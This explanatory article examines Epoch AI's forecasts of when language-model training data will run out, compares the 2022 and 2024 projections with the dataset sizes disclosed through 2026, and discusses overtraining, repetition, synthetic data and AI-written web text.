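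Better data efficiency would delay the date when data runs out. If models came to need half as much data for the same performance, high-quality data would last about 1.4 years longer. If the requirement fell by about 39% every year, training datasets would never outgrow the supply. Villalobos and Ho thought large gains were plausible because unlabelled data had never been scarce, so researchers had not tried very hard to use less of it. They pointed to EfficientZero, a program that had learned Atari games from unusually little play.

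They wrote that synthetic data, which models generate, could make the stock of data "virtually infinite", but they were unsure how useful it would be or how much it would cost. Readers of *Will we run out of ML data?* on the forum LessWrong also saw a threat in synthetic data. One recalled that as Google Translate improved, people posted machine-translated versions of their websites, and developers collecting translations as training data had to work hard to screen them out. Another replied that text nobody can distinguish from human writing must be good enough to train on, but later withdrew the argument.

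Another possible solution was to train on several kinds of data together, since images and video might make up for a lack of text. Readers of the original study disagreed about how much this would help. One thought the supply of visual data was nearly unlimited, while human text was finite and probably past its peak because machines write more and more of what appears online. Others answered that video is finite too. At 500 hours uploaded a minute, ten years of YouTube come to about 2.6 billion hours. If each second yields ten tokens, which is a guess, that is roughly 90 trillion tokens, about eight times the high-quality text stock but far less than the estimate for all text. The comparison depends almost entirely on this guess, since 100 tokens a second would make the total ten times larger. The forecast doesn't settle whether text or visual data is scarcer, because low-quality text runs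 out before images in its historical projection but after them in its compute projection.

Villalobos and Ho did not treat their dates as a direct forecast of a slowdown. They called the assumption that current trends would continue without major gains in data efficiency "unrealistic", and put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%. That estimate was the geometric mean of answers from a poll of some Epoch AI staff. A later reply to a reader of *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures* described a "soft consensus" at the institute that data would probably be a smaller obstacle than compute, but said this was more intuition than rigorous research.

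## Have datasets grown as projected since 2022?

The largest disclosed language datasets grew faster than the rate estimated in the 2022 study until spring 2025, but those disclosed in 2026 are no larger. Epoch AI's researchers had meanwhile raised their estimate of the growth rate and greatly increased their estimate of the data stock.

### The 2024 forecast

In June 2024 Villalobos and colleagues published a rewritten version of *Will we run out of data?*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. They counted text in tokens instead of words, dropped images and fitted the historical trend to about 80 large language models from 2010 to 2024. The new slope was 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (interval 0.27 to 0.48), which means datasets become 2.4 times as large each year, compared with 1.66 times in the 2022 study.

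The later forecast doesn't separate the effect of its later starting date from that of its narrower sample. Epoch AI's table of language models allows a rough comparison, though neither forecast used exactly these models. The median dataset is about 10 million data points for the 12 models from 2010 to 2013 and about 350 billion for the 24 models from 2022. That is growth of nearly 0.5 OOM a year, more than twice the 2022 slope, even without any later models. Starting in 2010 instead of 1990 could therefore explain the whole increase, and restricting the sample to large language models may even have lowered the slope.

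Villalobos and colleagues left out images because they thought text was more likely to run short. They estimated that all the video online was equivalent to about a quadrillion tokens, similar to the amount of text on the web. But at the 30 tokens per second they assumed, ten years of YouTube should come to 300 trillion tokens, not the 100 trillion they give, and all online video should come to about 4 quadrillion.

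The new estimate of the text stock starts from the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues searched Google for 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web pages. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google returns 10 million results, the index holds about 10 billion pages. Their median estimate was 250 billion pages, and they put the text on the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens.

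They assumed that 10% to 40% of this text was good enough for training and that training on it repeatedly could be equivalent to having up to five times as much. Their published estimate of the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Taking 20% as usable and multiplying by 3.2 for repetition gives a similar figure, about 330 trillion.

The separate estimate for high-quality text was dropped because of newer research on web data. Penedo and colleagues showed in 2023 that models trained on carefully filtered web text could outperform those trained on curated collections such as books and papers, which had made up about half of the 2022 estimate. The web is far larger than those collections, so this finding raised the estimate of good text about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found the same year that models could make several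 passes over their data without much harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

The effective stock counts repeated use of the same tokens, whereas the 2022 definition of dataset size ignores repeats. A model trained for four passes over 75 trillion tokens has a dataset of 75 trillion but has used 300 trillion tokens' worth of the effective stock. If the historical sizes count only unique tokens, the historical projection could put exhaustion more than a year too late. The projection from compute avoids this problem because compute determines how many tokens a model processes, including repeats.

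Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight. Their median exhaustion date was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. By then, a compute-optimal model would use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations and 400 trillion tokens.

The date comes earlier if developers overtrain their models, which means training them on more data than is compute-optimal so that a smaller, cheaper model is good enough. Fivefold overtraining means five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. With compute held fixed, it takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much data. At 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, datasets grow that much in 11 months, so the median date becomes 2027. Hundredfold overtraining takes ten times as much data and moves the date to 2025. Meta's Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024 and trained on 15 trillion tokens, was already overtrained by a factor of about 11.

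### Growth up to 2025

Qwen3, a family of language models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, was trained on about twice as many words as the 2022 study's growth rate predicts. The study's largest language dataset was FLAN's, with 1.87 trillion words in September 2021. Growth of 0.22 orders of magnitude a year from that point gives 12 trillion words by April 2025, and the slightly faster rate in the 2022 forecast gives 13 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which is 27 trillion words at 0.75 words per token. That also exceeds the 20 trillion words given by the top of the study's interval, 0.28 orders of magnitude a year.

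The 2022 projection from compute was no more accurate. It implied about 12 trillion words for the largest model of 2025, assuming a far larger compute budget than Qwen3's. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Qwen3 model took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a sixteenth of the projected budget. Compute-optimal training on that smaller budget would take 4 trillion tokens, and Alibaba used nine times as many. The factor of nine is approximate because the rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, while the largest Qwen3 model, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion. Still, overtraining is the most likely reason that demand for data outgrew the forecast.

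Qwen3's 27 trillion words also exceed the upper end of the 2022 interval for high-quality text, which was 17 trillion. But the two figures measure different things, because Qwen3's data covers 119 languages and dialects and includes trillions of synthetic tokens that Alibaba's earlier models generated, while Villalobos and colleagues based the 2022 stock on human text in largely English collections. Alibaba's researchers also extracted trillions of tokens from PDF documents. If most of that text was high quality, the 2022 estimate probably missed some of the human text available in books, papers and reports.

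Repetition also complicates the comparison, because Alibaba's researchers don't state whether Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens include repeats. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with an average of 1.73 passes over its data. With the same amount of repetition, Qwen3 would have about 21 trillion unique tokens, or 16 trillion words. That is inside the 2022 interval and only about a third more than the slope predicts from FLAN. However, FLAN's entry is almost certainly an overcount, and 16 trillion words is still three times what the slope predicts from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model. The slope of 0.22 was probably too low for the largest datasets, though by less than their reported sizes suggest.

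Epoch AI has since published a much faster growth rate of 3.7 times a year, or 0.57 orders of magnitude (OOM), alongside its table of language models up to August 2025. Part of this growth occurred because small benchmark datasets dropped out of the sample, since every model in the table from 2024 and 2025 used more than a trillion data points. The typical dataset therefore grew faster than the largest one. Excluding a doubtful entry for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the largest dataset grew from 850 million words in November 2011 to Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, an average of 0.34 OOM a year.

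The 0.34 figure is more relevant to forecasting when the largest dataset will use up the stock. It is close to the 2024 paper's 0.38, a rate at which Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have grown to 36 trillion a year later.

### Sizes disclosed in 2026

Another year at that rate would have given a dataset of about 86 trillion tokens by April 2026. Even growth from Qwen3 at the 2022 slope would have given 60 trillion. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have disclosed much smaller datasets. The table uses the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and the report on Beam. For Kimi K2.5, it adds the 15.5 trillion tokens reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) to the further 15 trillion that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

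| Model | Tokens processed (trillions) | What the developers disclosed about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.5 | The second 15 trillion included other media as well as text |
| Trinity Large | 17 | A sample from a mix of 20 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | A corpus of more than 32 trillion |
| A.X K2 | 8.2 | Partly synthetic |
| LLM-jp-4 | 10.5 | 6.3 trillion of broad text, then 4.2 trillion with more mathematics and code |
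| Beam | 23.8 | 13.7 trillion unique tokens |

The largest of these, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used slightly fewer tokens than Qwen3. The largest dataset would have to grow twelvefold from there in about two years to reach the 400 trillion tokens that the 2024 forecast projects for 2028. The disclosed sizes suggest a later date than the forecast's median, unless developers with secret datasets are far ahead.

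A shortage of text overall probably doesn't explain the pause, because 33 trillion tokens is only about a tenth of the estimated effective stock. Slower growth in compute may have contributed. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI described a slowdown in the growth of training compute, but expected growth to resume because companies were still building computing capacity.

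Some kinds of text are scarce, though. Beam's developers had less code than they wanted, so they made 2.3 passes over it. They also made 2.1 passes over their text on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but used only about 70% of their multilingual web text.

The shortage is worse for small languages, which a single figure for the worldwide stock can't show. The developers of Arkios, a model for English and Nepali, could find only about 4.18 billion unique Nepali tokens for a training run of 150 billion tokens (*Arkios*, 2026). If Nepali made up a tenth of the training data, the model would have gone through the whole Nepali corpus 3.6 times. The developers expected a larger model to improve mainly in English unless they found more Nepali text.

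### Undisclosed datasets

The 2026 table leaves out the leading closed models because their developers rarely publish dataset sizes. Villalobos and colleagues excluded GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra from their 2024 trend for the same reason. Assuming compute-optimal training, they estimated from compute that each model had used about 13 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's later table lists only 4.9 trillion data points for GPT-4. Estimates made this way also can't be used to test whether developers overtrain, because the method assumes no overtraining.

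The entry for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, is more important because it would be by far the largest dataset on record. Epoch AI lists it at 150 trillion data points and gives no basis for the number. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation mentions only "trillions of tokens" and 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI probably inferred the number from its estimate of training compute, 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* lists 5.13 billion active parameters, meaning those used for each token. At 6 operations per active parameter per token, the compute estimate implies 159 trillion tokens, close to the listed figure.

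The compute estimate is uncertain. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, the reported hours would correspond to about 100 trillion tokens in 16-bit or 200 trillion in 8-bit. The hours might also include later stages of training. Most importantly, the calculation gives the number of tokens processed, which can exceed the size of the dataset. A model could process 150 trillion tokens by making ten passes over 15 trillion, and its dataset would be 15 trillion tokens under the 2022 definition.

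If the 150 trillion tokens were all unique, the largest dataset would have grown tenfold in the 16 months after Llama 3, and half the effective stock would already be in use. If they were mostly repeats, Qwen3 would still have the largest dataset. The published information doesn't show which is true, so this entry should get little weight in any trend estimate.

### Repeated and synthetic text

Synthetic data makes dataset size easier to inflate. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large's training mix, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of web text made by having models rephrase existing text. Under the 2022 definition, a second pass over a page adds nothing to dataset size, but a paraphrase counts as new data. A developer with a trillion tokens could make eight passes over them and report a dataset of 1 trillion, or train once on the originals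 and seven paraphrases of each page and report 8 trillion. Paraphrases may well teach a model more than exact repeats do, but the two datasets differ far less in information than in size.

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that the evidence on synthetic data was mixed. Synthetic data had worked well in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics, programming and games. Elsewhere, repeated training on model outputs could make a model's output more uniform and less realistic, a problem known as model collapse. Adding human text to the training data reduced this risk.

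Developers have since used synthetic data on a very large scale, including for Qwen3 and Trinity Large. This is good evidence that they find it useful, because producing it takes compute. Measuring how much human text it can replace would require training otherwise identical models with different shares of synthetic text, and a report on a single finished model doesn't provide that comparison.

Developers also collect machine-written text without intending to. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues measured how common it is in the Common Crawl archive in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). They ran an AI detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

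The 35% figure is less certain than the 10%, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and those pages aren't a random sample. The detector also makes mistakes, flagging about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release, according to Pew Research Center, which carried out the study. The researchers ran 62,370 pages through a stronger commercial detector as well, and the two gave the same result for 96% of them. Even so, the share of AI text has clearly risen, from about 1% of .com pages in early 2022 to 9% in early 2026.

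This has little effect on the exhaustion date so far. Removing 10% of the web's text would shrink the stock by 0.05 OOM, less than two months of growth at 0.38 OOM a year. The larger problem is that developers can't cleanly separate human text from AI text. DeepSeek's researchers filtered out mass-produced and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, but a page someone wrote with AI help is harder to classify. A dataset size for 2026 can therefore include human text, paraphrases the developer commissioned and AI text collected with the web pages, in unknown proportions.

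Epoch AI's researchers have raised a related problem with measuring training compute. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's compute should include the compute used to train the large one. Dataset size has the same problem, because a model trained on synthetic text learns indirectly from the larger model's training data, none of which counts towards its own dataset size.
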